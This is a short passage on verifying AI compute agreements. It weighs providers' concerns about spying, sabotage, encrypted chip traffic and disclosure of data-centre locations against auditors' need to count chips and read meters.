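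Providers also worry that monitoring equipment could be used for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues propose equipment with no internet connection and a simple, published design that both sides can inspect. If chips encrypt the data they exchange, however, a tap is useful only if the provider shares the key, which then becomes another secret to protect. A list of data centre locations could also help an attacker, although the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

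These objections justify limiting how an auditor sees parameters, code and customers' data. They are much weaker reasons to stop the auditor from counting chips or reading a meter, or to show it only one of several sites.
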